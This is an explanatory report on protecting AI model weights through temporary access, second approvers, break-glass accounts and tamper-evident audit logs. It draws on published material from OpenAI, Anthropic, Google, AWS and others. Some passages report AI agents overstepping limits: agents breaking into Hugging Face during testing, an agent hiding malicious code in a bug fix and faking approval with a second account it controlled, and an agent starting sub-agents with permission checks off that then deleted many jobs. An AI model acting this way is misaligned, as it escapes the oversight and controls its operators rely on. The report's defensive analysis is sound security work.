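| Method | What stops at the end of the grant | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary group membership | New logins, once each system learns of the removal | Sessions and tokens that already include the group |
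| SSH certificate | New logins | The open session and any program Ben started in it |
| Temporary cloud role | Requests for new credentials | Credentials Ben obtained earlier, until they expire |
| Proxy | New commands | A command that is already running |

Access through an AWS role can last almost 12 hours past the end of a grant. If Ben requests 12-hour credentials at 15:59, a minute before his grant ends, he can read the checkpoint until 03:59 the next morning. The access service can prevent this by limiting the credentials' lifetime to the time left in the grant. AWS administrators can also block a role's existing sessions by denying all requests made with credentials issued before a chosen time.

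An open SSH session can continue indefinitely after Ben's access expires, so the access service has to close it. The service can run the session in a temporary virtual machine and delete the machine at 16:00, which also ends any background programs and destroys any working copies there. This could interrupt Ben in the middle of a diagnosis, so the service should warn him beforehand and let him ask for more time. Deleting the machine doesn't remove a copy he has already moved to another machine.

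### AccessManager at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) is the most detailed public account from an AI developer. It describes AccessManager, an internal service that sends each request to approvers chosen by a policy, which can be strict or flexible depending on the resource. Access to storage that contains model weights needs approval from more than one party. Grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period unless renewed.

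OpenAI also built GPT-4 into the service to suggest narrower roles. When an employee searches for a resource, the model proposes roles that give access to it. Without suggestions, an employee who doesn't know which of several hundred roles to request may choose a broad one that is sure to work. The employee can reject a wrong suggestion, and so can the approvers if the role requires them. But the employee has little reason to reject a role that is too broad, so catching that mistake probably depends on the approvers.

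The 2024 account omits how long grants last and how many people can request access to weights. In that account, access expires only for sensitive resources, and exceptions are allowed for research, with other controls to compensate. AccessManager could therefore have left a lot of standing privilege in place.

OpenAI's 2026 job posting for an identity manager suggests that AccessManager had not eliminated broad standing privilege, because one of the manager's tasks is to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access". OpenAI wants routine access to be automatic, and sensitive access to depend on context and end after a limited time. It also wants a catalogue of resources, with their owners, sensitivity and use, so that access decisions are explainable. The posting's measures of success include less friction for legitimate work as well as reduced privilege.

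OpenAI announced wider changes in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that OpenAI had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, among other changes. It doesn't specify whether those privileges belonged to people or workloads, or how many remain.

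OpenAI said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is unclear how much of the delay came from just-in-time access, because the standards also included stronger isolation for untrusted code and tighter network restrictions, and many workloads had not yet moved to the new environments. Still, OpenAI's experience shows that adding such controls late, while large projects are running, can be expensive. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that, according to one of Reuters' sources, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work that month.

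### What other operators have measured

Temporary access is well established outside AI. ramimac.me's list *Just-in-Time Cloud Access* (2023, updated 2025) links to write-ups from 22 companies, including Netflix, Airbnb and Coinbase. But few operators publish results, and those that do measure different things.

Li reports that before Segment introduced its service, it compared the privileged roles its employees had with those they had used in the past 30 days, and found that 60 percent of the access was unused. After Segment introduced the service, the number of people with access to administrator roles fell by 90 percent, and no permanent access to privileged cloud roles remained.

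The 90 percent figure refers to people who have access at a given moment. More people had used the roles during the previous 30 days than still had access at the end of that period, because the service had already removed some people's access. Even more people could get access by asking, but Li doesn't say how many.

Google reports that grants of temporary membership typically last less than a day. Grants for its most sensitive roles are so rare that staff review every one afterwards, partly to find out which new tool would have made it unnecessary. If Ben's grant were reviewed this way, the storage team might add the missing command to its proxy, and the next engineer wouldn't need to read the file.

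Google estimates that its programme to keep people from directly accessing production systems could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of outages. The estimate comes from reviewing a sample of incident reports and extrapolating to the rest (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019, *Zero Touch Prod*). It covers automation and safety checks as well as temporary access. Because it concerns accidents, it is weak evidence about theft.

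In Microsoft's IT department, elevated privileges normally last four to eight hours. Someone who steals an administrator's smartcard and PIN has no administrator rights until they get through the request process. Microsoft has also reduced standing access for administrators of its source code and requires them to use just-in-time elevation. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) rates progress on 18 security objectives, three of which have reached their target, but its summary doesn't include the number of people who still have standing access.

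### Person-hours of access

As an illustration, 40 engineers with permanent access to a checkpoint store have 40 × 168 = 6,720 person-hours of access a week. If the group instead receives 25 two-hour grants a week, the total falls to 50 person-hours, more than 99 percent less. The table shows how much the reduction depends on the length of the grants and on removing access promptly.

| Arrangement | Person-hours a week | Fall |
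|---|---|---|
| Permanent access for 40 engineers | 6,720 | None |
| 25 grants of two hours | 50 | 99.3% |
| 25 grants of eight hours | 200 | 97.0% |
| 25 grants of two hours, with removal once a day | 350 | 94.8% |
| 25 grants of one week, each to a different engineer | 4,200 | 37.5% |
| Access for one engineer on call at all times | 168 | 97.5% |

The daily-removal row is based on the assumption that grants end at random times, so each lasts an average of 12 extra hours. A daily clean-up job then adds more access time than extending every grant from two hours to eight.

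Tenable argues that just-in-time access can cut identity risks by 75 percent or more, and gives the example of an employee who has access for 40 hours of a 168-hour week. That removes 76 percent of the hours but not an equal share of the risk, because an attacker who tricks employees into opening malicious files will mostly succeed while they are at work, when they have access.

With 25 two-hour grants, a thief who obtains a random engineer's login at a random moment finds an active grant less than 1 percent of the time. But a thief who keeps access to the engineer's laptop can wait for a grant, which each engineer receives about every 11 days on average. Copying an 810-gigabyte model in two hours requires only a 0.9-gigabit-per-second connection.

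The thief can also request access in the engineer's name. Since 40 engineers can still make requests, an attacker has as many accounts to choose from as before. Cutting that number to ten would help more against this kind of attack than shortening the grants from two hours to one.

### Delay and the ways around it

If each of the 25 requests took 20 minutes to approve, the engineers would wait a total of a little over eight hours a week. That is a small loss for most companies. The loss is much larger if a training run can't continue until someone gets access, because 16,384 idle GPUs waste about 5,460 GPU-hours in 20 minutes. In Ben's case, the run has already restarted from an older checkpoint, so the delay takes up only his own time.

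Companies can avoid some waiting by scheduling access in advance. An on-call engineer could receive the role at the start of a shift and lose it at the end, without having to request it at 3 a.m. In the illustration, this adds up to 168 person-hours of access a week, more than three times the total for two-hour grants. One account would also always be able to read checkpoints, and an attacker could learn from the rota whose it was.

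The choice of approver affects how quickly and how carefully requests are reviewed. At Segment, a single engineering manager once handled every request. Li describes an unfamiliar colleague asking for an administrator role to "debug", and the manager, who has other work to do, approving it. Segment moved these decisions to people who work closely with each system. Li reports much faster responses and expects these approvers to be better at noticing when a request is too broad.

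People who find requests tedious will ask for more time than they need. If Ben expects to need two hours but might need three, he loses nothing by asking for eight, and the approver seldom has a reason to refuse. A short default duration that is easy to extend works better, because Ben has to confirm that he is still using the access.

Extensions can turn temporary access into standing privilege. Segment offers a type of grant that is extended each time the engineer uses the role, so people don't have to repeat requests for everyday work. But someone who uses the role every day never loses it, and an intruder who uses the engineer's account also extends the grant. Segment doesn't offer this option for its more sensitive roles. For access to model weights, a company could limit the number of extensions and then require a new request with a new reason.

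Copying is a more serious workaround. A researcher who needs the same checkpoint every morning may save a copy in a personal folder on the first day and never request access again. The access service's records would show that the grant ended on time, but the researcher would still have the weights in a folder with weaker access rules. The company may be worse protected than if the researcher had permanent access to the original, where it could at least see each read. None of the operators above reports how often this happens.

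A company can make checkpoints harder to copy by letting researchers work on them only in temporary workspaces that can't reach personal folders. It also needs to make this approved method convenient. For example, a researcher could get access to one model for the length of a project, with a login check each morning instead of a daily access request. The researcher would still have some standing privilege, but only over one model and in a workspace the company can monitor.

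These controls suit research less well than routine maintenance, because researchers often can't predict what access they will need. Microsoft found that taking away people's flexibility caused friction even when they supported the security goal, and it began exploring a separate approach for developers. Competition also puts pressure on AI companies to move quickly. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. This is one former employee's view, but it is consistent with OpenAI's admission that it had to delay research to catch up on security.

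### Automatic approval

Many requests don't justify interrupting a colleague. An access service can approve them automatically if they pass the policy check, and still record the reason and set an expiry time. Google's proxies let people run commands such as listing resource use without approval, but a second person must approve commands that delete files or could otherwise do harm.

Under Sourcegraph's *Cloud Access Control Policy*, nobody has access to the software company's own installations by default, but any employee can request access, even write access to a database, and get it automatically. This prevents accidents by people who have forgotten what access they have, and it removes unused access. It does little to stop a thief with an employee's login, who can make the same request.

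The thief still has to request access, and may not know what a normal request looks like. Microsoft notes that just-in-time elevation creates signals defenders can detect. An alert on a request made at an unusual hour, or by someone with no open incident, is useful only if a person or program can respond before the thief finishes. Delaying unusual grants by a few minutes would allow more time to respond and would barely affect most users.

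One sensible rule is to require a colleague's approval for any checkpoint access that could reveal or change the weights. Ben's hash comparison does neither, so the proxy can run it immediately. Reading the damaged pieces reveals some of the weights, so it should need approval, as should any write access.

Small requests can add up, as they can with an AI agent's file reads. If the company automatically approved reads of up to 1 percent of a checkpoint, a thief could collect the whole model in 100 requests. The proxy would therefore need to limit the total each person reads, including reads under earlier grants.

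## Second approvers, insiders and emergency access

Ben can't approve his own request to read the damaged checkpoint. Under two-party authorization, a sensitive action, or the access needed for it, requires a second person's consent. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares this to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and recommends it for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. The comparison slightly overstates the protection, because two people at a vault can both see what leaves it, while an approver usually clicks once and doesn't see what the requester does over the next two hours.

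### What a second person adds

A second approver most clearly helps against stolen accounts. Suppose 40 engineers can request access to weights, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance each year of taking over any given employee's account.

| Rule | What the attacker must take over | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | Any one of the 40 accounts | 33% |
| Any of the 40 can approve a colleague's request | Any two of the 40 | 6% |
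| Only five other employees can approve | One of the 40 and one of the five | 1.6% |

The table assumes that break-ins are independent. A malicious software update that reached every laptop would give the attacker both accounts at once.

It also assumes that approvers never approve a false request. If they approve one in five requests that a thief makes from a colleague's account, a thief who needs only one account succeeds about 7 percent of the time. That is four times the figure in the last row, so having careful approvers matters more here than having few of them.

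The second person helps catch careless mistakes by reading the request. Ben might ask for every checkpoint of `run-117` when he needs only one, or type the wrong folder into a command that deletes files. A colleague who knows the storage system has a fair chance of noticing either mistake.

A malicious employee has to deceive or recruit the approver. Deception is easy when the employee has a real reason for access. Ben could get approval for a genuine fault, diagnose it, and copy the checkpoint in the same session. Approving a single command therefore gives more protection than approving a whole session.

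A second-approver rule doesn't stop two people who agree to steal the weights if one can request access and the other can approve it. If any of the 40 engineers can approve any other's request, there are 780 such pairs. If only ten engineers can request access and five other people can approve it, there are 50. A manager who can pressure a subordinate into approving a request doesn't need a willing partner.

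Approval by habit is probably a more common failure than collusion. At 25 grants a week, approvers handle 1,300 requests a year and may never see a malicious one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes this effect among employees who use its coding agent. They usually have to review any command that isn't on their approved list. This review seems weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, which Anthropic thinks is probably because almost no review finds anything malicious. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

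Approvers may take more care over requests for access to weights, which they approve less often. A company can test this by occasionally sending them fake requests and counting how many they approve.

### Conditions for a useful approval

The approver must be a different person, and a different account doesn't guarantee that. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an AI agent attacked a real open-source project. The agent hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval for the change.

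A company can make this harder by giving each employee one account and one hardware key. If Ana runs ten AI agents, an approval from any of them should count as Ana's. Two copies of the same model aren't very independent approvers, because a malicious instruction that works on one will often work on the other.

The approver must also see exactly what will happen. Suppose Ben asks to run a script called `diagnose.sh` and his colleague Carla approves it. If Ben can edit the script afterwards, Carla has approved only a file name. The approval should instead cover the script's hash, shortened here, and the proxy should refuse to run anything else:

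```
action    : run
script    : sha256:77ab...
object    : checkpoints/run-117/step-48000
output    : text report, at most 100 kilobytes
requester : ben@example.org
approver  : carla@example.org
```

Carla can judge this request better than "access for debugging", partly because the output limit means the report can't contain much of the model.

### Changing the rules through code

Neither condition helps if Ben can change the rule that requires approval. Many companies keep their access rules in a code repository, and a program applies each change to the live systems. The change Ben needs could be one line:

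```
  role: checkpoint-reader
-   approvals_required: 1
+   approvals_required: 0
```

He could also act less noticeably by adding a second account to the group of approvers, widening the list of requests that the access service approves automatically, or altering the program that applies the rules. A company should review each of these changes at least as strictly as the most sensitive access the change could allow. It should apply the same standard to the right to create registration entries in SPIRE or edit a key service's policy, since either can be used to gain access to the weights.

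Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such controls for repositories that hold model weights or security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, particular teams own the critical files, and every change must have a cryptographic signature. The signature shows whose key signed a change, which helps against forgery but not against a malicious author who signs with their own key.

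Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, including minor updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. Those updates need care because an attacker could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful line as a small correction.

By April 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model checking proposed changes for mismatches between their stated purpose and actual effect. Anthropic also runs automatic tests of security rules, such as a test that two machines that shouldn't exchange network traffic can't. A similar test could attempt to read the released weights from an account with no approval and block any change that allows the read.

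Human review covers most of the significant code that Anthropic uses directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. An administrator might also bypass the repository by editing the live settings by hand. To catch this, the company has to regularly compare the live settings with the approved ones, using a program that the administrator can't change.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

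AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic first activated in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4. Its security half is meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic added more than 100 security controls for it, and 5.2 percent of its employees then worked in security or related roles.

Under the two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must log in with a physical security key, justify the access and get a second person's authorization at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period.

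Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, which helps when an approved person tries to steal them. For example, at a limit of 100 megabits per second, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take 18 hours, nine times the length of Ben's grant. Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary and expected to lower them over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult.

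The standard also applies to models on other companies' machines. Anthropic requires those companies to have equivalent controls, including code review by more than one person, protections against insiders, and approval of access for model deployments.

Anthropic's later accounts show modest changes in what it discloses about approvals and insiders:

| Date | What needs a second person's approval | Employees who can get access to systems with weights |
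|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Recommended for all systems behind frontier models | No separate treatment |
| May 2025 | Access to weights | Outside the standard |
| February 2026 | Access to weights and "other sensitive resources" | Outside; protection would need more investment than Anthropic has achieved |
| August 2026 | Access to weights | Outside; Anthropic says no frontier developer meets this bar |

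The February report lists ten notable controls. Two of them make stolen credentials less useful. Privileged cloud identities must log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations. These two controls may not be new, because the 2025 report already mentioned session timeouts and access rules that depend on context.

According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten controls of the same kinds but redacts caveats on six without identifying which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-party rule has a significant exception. In 2025, Anthropic's plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some existed then.

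When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Fifteen months later, the standard still didn't cover those insiders. As of October 2026, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by both human and AI insiders. This could detect a theft that two colluding employees had approved, though perhaps only after they had taken the weights.

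Anthropic removes some details from its public security roadmap to avoid informing attackers, but gives the full version to all full-time employees. This policy is reasonable if outsiders are the main worry, but it also gives a malicious employee a better view of the company's defences.

### The dispute over insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on May 14, 2025, shortly before the company activated ASL-3. The policy listed "internal employees" and "corporate espionage teams" among the attackers that the ASL-3 standard should stop. A footnote excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights.

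Critics on LessWrong, an online forum, focused on the espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also run Claude in their own data centres. The critics argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and extract the weights if an executive backed it. Anthropic would then be failing to protect against a group that its own standard covers. The critics thought such a theft unlikely and were mainly concerned with whether the policy meant what it appeared to mean.

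An Anthropic employee replied that the May update had put this threat out of scope, because "insider" can include people at partner companies who have authorized access. The critics answered that almost everyone takes the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. They estimated that the broader definition would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

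Later in the exchange, the employee said the exclusion was meant for people authorized to access the weights themselves. Cloud staff who could reach the machines but lacked that authorization were still in scope, and the employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. A member of Anthropic's security leadership added that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment it uses.

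The policy's text supports the critics' reading of "insider". The footnote is attached to "internal employees", and a separate clause requires Anthropic to show how models in a partner's environment meet the same criteria. Anthropic also requires its partners to have "insider threat protections". This treats partner staff as insiders of some kind, but more naturally as insiders at the partner than at Anthropic.

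The text doesn't support the employee's narrow reading of "access" either. An engineer who maintains inference servers but never opens a weight file still has access to a system that processes weights. Read literally, the footnote excludes that engineer and could exclude a large share of Anthropic's technical staff. The employee acknowledged not knowing why Anthropic worded the footnote that way.

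Both sides eventually agreed that the standard covers cloud staff without authorized access. They still disagreed about whether the machines could protect the weights from the companies that own the hardware. One commenter pointed out that Amazon's servers are designed to give its own staff no way into customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. The critics replied that a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware could probably still get the weights. The question remained unsettled because neither side cited a test of the machines that run Claude.

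Another commenter pointed out that criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a standard that excludes many employees may protect less against criminals than it appears to. Two-party approval partly addresses this, since the criminals would also need to deceive or compromise an approver.

The employee said they would argue for clearer wording in the next policy. But one appendix of Anthropic's February 2026 report still counts people who "can request time-limited access" as sophisticated insiders, while another mentions only sophisticated insiders and people with persistent access. Neither appendix makes clear whether a partner's staff can be insiders.

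### The right to request access

Under the footnote's definition, the ability to request access is itself a privilege, whether or not Anthropic intended this. If 40 engineers move from permanent access to two-hour grants, all 40 remain sophisticated insiders, even with a second approver.

How much the right to request is worth to a thief depends on how likely someone is to refuse.

A company should therefore review who can request or approve access as often as it reviews who has it, and remove either right from anyone who hasn't used it for, say, 90 days. With shorter lists, though, there may be nobody available to request or approve access during an incident at night.

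### When the approval system fails

Emergency access, also called break-glass access, is a way in reserved for when the normal access service can't be used. For example, if the company's identity provider fails, nobody can log in to the access service to request or approve access. This also locks out the engineers who could repair the identity provider, because they normally get their own access through the same service.

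A company may need emergency access when the identity provider or access service is down, when a faulty rule has locked out every administrator, or when an attacker controls the identity system and the defenders need a way in that doesn't depend on it. Slow approval isn't a good reason to use emergency access, because the company can add approvers to the rota instead.

The emergency account should be able to repair the systems that grant access, but shouldn't have permission to read weights. This limit is incomplete because someone who can repair an issuer can usually make it sign an identity that the checkpoint store accepts. Encrypting the checkpoints helps if the emergency account can't administer the key service and the key service doesn't rely on that issuer alone.

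The emergency path must not depend on the system it is meant to repair, and such dependencies are easy to miss. For example, the emergency password may be in a vault that requires the company login, or in a safe behind a door whose badge reader depends on that login.

| Part | Normal path | Emergency path |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Company identity provider | Local account on the system, with its own credential |
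| Approval | Access service | Two people who must both be present |
| Connection | Company network login | Separate management network or a console in the data centre |
| Instructions | Internal website | Printed copy beside the credential |
| Alerts | Company chat and email | Phone calls through an outside provider |
| Record | Central log | Separate log that the account can't delete |

The credential can be a hardware key in a sealed bag inside a safe, with its PIN stored elsewhere, or the company can split a password among several people. In Shamir's secret sharing, a computer treats the secret as the point where a line crosses the vertical axis, and gives each person another point on the line. Any two people can combine their points to find the line and recover the secret.

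For example, take the secret 7 and the line f(x) = 7 + 5x, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The three shares are f(1) = 1, f(2) = 6 and f(3) = 0. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so f(0) is 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 in this arithmetic. One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line through that point. Real systems use much larger numbers, and the slope must be random.

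If three people each hold a share of the password and any two shares can recover it, the company can still get in when one person is asleep or has lost their share, but a thief with only one share can't. Combining the shares puts the whole password on one machine, so the company should replace it after every use.

Every attempt to log in to the emergency account should alert the security team and at least one senior person who can't use the account. Opening the safe that holds the credential should also trigger an alert, because a thief might take the credential and use it later. If nobody has declared an emergency, recipients should treat the alert as a break-in and disable the account.

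Someone who didn't take part should review each use of the emergency account within a day or so. The reviewer compares the recorded commands with the fault, looks for any accounts, keys or rules created during the repair and left behind, and asks why the normal path failed. If people use the emergency account every week, it has become a routine way in with fewer checks.

Drills are needed to find out whether the emergency credential works and the phone calls get through. They should include cutting off the identity provider, since a drill may otherwise succeed only because the normal login still works.

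Emergency accounts are a form of standing privilege. Two accounts that are always active provide 336 account-hours of access a week, compared with 50 person-hours for 25 two-hour grants. Keeping the credentials offline makes the accounts much harder to exploit, but an attacker who can't steal the credentials might disable the access service, hoping that tired engineers will use them on a machine the attacker already controls. The company should therefore keep a clean laptop in the safe with the credentials and require two people for emergency access, even at 02:00.

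## What the audit trail must record

Suppose a copy of the damaged checkpoint turns up on a server outside the company a month after Ben's repair. An investigator would need to find out who or what read the checkpoint, under which grant, who approved the grant, and where the data went. The audit trail is the set of linked records the investigator would use to answer these questions. It is a company's main way to detect misuse of the access that remains, though it doesn't reduce anyone's access.

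Kubernetes' *Auditing* lists seven facts that its log can record: what happened, when, who started it, what it affected, where the system observed it, where the request came from and where it was going. The list leaves out the grant and the approval, because Kubernetes handles neither. The log also covers only requests to the API server. If Ben opens a shell in a pod, Kubernetes can record that he opened it, but not what he types there or which files he reads from cloud storage. The investigator therefore needs records from several systems.

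| Record | Where it comes from | What the investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation result | SPIRE server and agents | Which machine and image a job ran on |
| Credential issue and expiry | The issuer | Who received a credential and how long it worked |
| Request and reason | Access service | What Ben asked for, and why |
| Approval | Access service | Who agreed, and to exactly what |
| Session commands | Proxy or session recorder | What Ben did with his access |
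| Object access | Checkpoint store | Which files each credential opened |
| Data volume | Checkpoint store and network equipment | How much someone read, and how much left the machine |
| Removal | Access service | Whether the access ended on time |
| Rule change | Code repository and live systems | Which rules applied that day, and who had changed them |
| Refusal | The system that refused | What someone tried to reach and couldn't |

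Where possible, each record should come from a system that the person or job it describes doesn't control. An attacker with root access to a machine can falsify that machine's own log, but the checkpoint store still records the reads, and a network switch still counts the bytes. Even a trustworthy system may copy false details into its log. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Audit Configuration (v1)* warns that the client can fake the name of its software and every source address except the last one listed.

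### An engineer reads a checkpoint

Ben's two-hour grant might leave these records:

```
13:52:10 request   id=R-812 who=ben object=run-117/step-48000
                   reason=INC-2291 hours=2
13:52:11 policy    request=R-812 rules=9f2c result=needs-approval
13:58:40 approval  request=R-812 by=carla grant=G-551
14:00:00 issue     grant=G-551 credential=C-77 to=ben expires=16:00:00
14:06:23 session   credential=C-77 session=S-33 machine=diag-12
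14:07:02 command   session=S-33 program=sha256:77ab...
14:07:05 read      credential=C-77 object=run-117/step-48000/part-31
                   gigabytes=10
14:31:48 refusal   credential=C-77 object=run-117/step-47000
16:00:00 expiry    credential=C-77
16:00:04 removal   grant=G-551 machine=diag-12 result=deleted
16:00:05 network   machine=diag-12 sent=40-kilobytes to=incident-tracker
```

The investigator starts at the read and works backwards. The read used credential C-77, which the issuer created for grant G-551. Carla approved that grant in response to request R-812. The investigator can trace these steps because each record repeats an identifier from an earlier one. If the records had only names and times, the investigator would have to guess which grant covered the read whenever Ben held two at once. The `rules` field identifies the version of the access rules in force at the time,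 since they may have changed.

Tracing the session forwards shows that Ben read 10 gigabytes, but the diagnostic machine sent out only 40 kilobytes before the access service deleted the machine, so this session almost certainly isn't the source of the stolen copy. The refusal at 14:31 is worth asking Ben about, though he probably just wanted to compare the damaged checkpoint with the previous one.

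### A training job reads a checkpoint

A job's trail has no approval for each read. Here is part of one for a single machine, after the scheduler restarts `run-117`:

```
01:50:12 machine   name=gpu-0417 evidence=tpm result=pass
02:13:40 submit    job=run-117 by=ana code=4e1d...
02:13:58 entry     job=run-117 by=scheduler parent=gpu-pool-a
02:14:31 workload  job=run-117 machine=gpu-0417 image=sha256:5b1e...
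                   certificate=X-9c
02:14:32 issue     certificate=X-9c credential=K-41 expires=03:14:32
02:14:40 read      credential=K-41 object=run-117/step-47000/part-17
                   rules=9f2c gigabytes=10
02:44:32 issue     certificate=X-9c credential=K-42 expires=03:44:32
```

The investigator follows this trail back to Ana, who submitted the job, and to the version of her code, which the image hash may not cover. This access has no approver, so the investigator looks for whoever wrote the rule that lets `run-117` read its own folder.

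The audit trail is weakest at 02:14:32, when the job exchanges its SPIFFE identity for a cloud credential. If the issuer records only the new credential, later actions cannot be traced back to that identity. The records from before and after the exchange may also be in different logs. When a role belongs to another account, AWS logs the request for temporary credentials in both accounts, but the job then uses those credentials in the role's account.

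### Where the link breaks

Sharing accounts is the simplest way to lose track of who did what. Ben's SSH certificate let him into the `checkpoint-reader` account, and if two engineers are using that account at once, a list of its commands doesn't show who ran which. The server has to record the certificate's name, `ben-INC-2291`, at login and attach a session number to every later command.

Role changes cause a similar problem in the cloud. Ben might take on a general support role and use it to take on the checkpoint role, so that the store's log names only the second role. AWS (2021) introduced a field called source identity to help investigators find the person who made such changes. Before that, they might have had to piece together several log entries, possibly from several accounts.

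Source identity holds a name that the caller sets when taking on the first role. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, it persists when one role takes on another, and nobody can change it during the session. The security company Red Canary used it to follow a test user through two role changes in the logs. But an administrator has to make the field compulsory and require the name to match the caller's login. Otherwise Ben could enter Carla's name, and the logs would attribute his actions to her through every later role.

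When a thousand machines share one identity, the store records them all as `run-117`, so an investigator can tell which job read the file but not which machine to examine. The certificate number in the trail above identifies the machine, provided that the issuer gives each machine its own certificate and either the store or the exchange service records the number.

When an agent borrows Ana's token, its records look like hers. Delegation helps an investigator only if the store logs both Ana's name and the agent's. Under a Kubernetes security guide reproduced by STIGA View, audit data should identify any users associated with an event, which for a delegated request means at least two. AWS's *CloudTrail* documents a similar field, `invokedByDelegate`, which identifies an outside vendor using access that a customer has delegated to it.

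According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because it has no record. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, and they might not have noticed if the agent had copied a file instead.

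### Keeping records safe from the people in them

The team that runs the storage shouldn't also administer the log of who reads from it. A company can send copies of all records to a separate account whose administrators have no access to weights. The storage there should be append-only, so that new records can be added but old ones can't be changed or deleted until a set date. The log administrators' own actions should be recorded in a log that they don't run.

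A hash chain makes later changes to records detectable. The log system computes a value for each record from that record's contents and the previous record's value. A toy example has three records, each showing how many gigabytes someone read. The chain starts from 0, and the system computes each value by multiplying the previous value by 7, adding the gigabytes, and keeping the remainder after division by 97.

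| Record | Gigabytes read | Original value | Value if someone changes 810 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 810 | 50 | 26 |
| 3 | 5 | 64 | 90 |

Changing the second record also changes the third value, from 64 to 90. Deleting the second record would make the last value 21. An auditor who wrote down 64 beforehand can therefore detect either change without keeping a copy of the records.

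A thief could easily defeat this toy formula by replacing 810 with 34, which still gives 50. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same result. A thief who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every value after the change, so the company has to sign the latest value or keep it somewhere the thief can't reach.

AWS applies this method in CloudTrail, which logs activity in a customer's account. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Once an hour, it lists those hashes in a digest file and signs the digest with a private key. According to AWS's *Custom implementations of CloudTrail log file integrity validation*, the signature covers the digest's end time, location and hash, and the previous digest's signature. The digests go into a separate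 folder, so the customer can give fewer people access to them than to the logs.

CloudTrail writes a digest every hour, even when nothing happened, so auditors can tell an hour without activity from one whose digest is missing. A customer's administrator can't secretly edit earlier records, but can create a gap by turning the feature off. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives the example of someone who disables it at noon on 2 January and enables it again at noon on 10 January. No digests cover the logs from those eight days, and the new chain starts without a link to the old one.

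Somebody also has to check the chain, because enabling the feature creates digests but doesn't validate anything. AWS provides a command that works backwards from the newest digest and reports any period it can't validate. An attack can break the chain, but so can a storage error that delays digests or delivers them out of order. Validation also doesn't prove that the records are true, since a record that was false when it entered the log still has a valid hash.

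A wrong clock can make an audit record misleading. If the checkpoint store's clock is five minutes slow, it records a 16:03 read as 15:58, so a read made after Ben's grant expired appears to fall within it. Machines should synchronize their clocks to a common source, and the central log should add the time at which each record arrives. A large difference between the two times means that a clock is wrong or the record arrived late.

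### When records stop

A company can lose audit records without being attacked. Kubernetes logs no audit events unless an administrator supplies an audit policy. When it sends events to an outside service, it holds up to 10,000 in a buffer by default and drops new ones if the buffer overflows. In an example from the Kubernetes documentation, an API server that handles 100 requests a second produces about 200 events a second. At that rate, the buffer could fill in about 50 seconds if the outside service stopped responding.

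Kubernetes has a stricter mode in which a request fails if the server can't log its arrival. This prevents unrecorded access, but a logging fault can then stop the cluster, and an attacker could cause such a fault deliberately. For a weight store, a reasonable compromise is to refuse people's reads when logging fails but let training jobs continue for a short time, with their records saved locally and sent later.

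The company should also get an alert when expected records don't arrive. Each machine can send a short record every minute, even when idle, and an alert can go out after, say, five minutes without one. Alerts should also cover drops in the counts of particular kinds of record, because one kind can stop arriving while the others continue.

From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use at Anthropic switched off the blocking of dangerous biology requests on platforms used by the company's contractors. According to The Next Web, the same setting stopped the logging of requests that would have been flagged. The count of flagged requests stayed at zero across 133 million exchanges, and an alert on that count might have ended the gap within days.

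A company that keeps raw records can repeat a check that failed the first time. Anthropic had kept the full transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Staff set aside those from Anthropic's own teams and from deliberate safety testing, read the remaining 62, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

### Volume and sampling

Records about people and credentials take up little space. In the hypothetical 60-day run, 1,000 workers obtain 2.88 million credentials. At one kilobyte per record, that is about 2.9 gigabytes. Ben's colleagues receive 1,300 grants a year, and if each grant leaves 20 records of the same size, the total is 26 megabytes a year.

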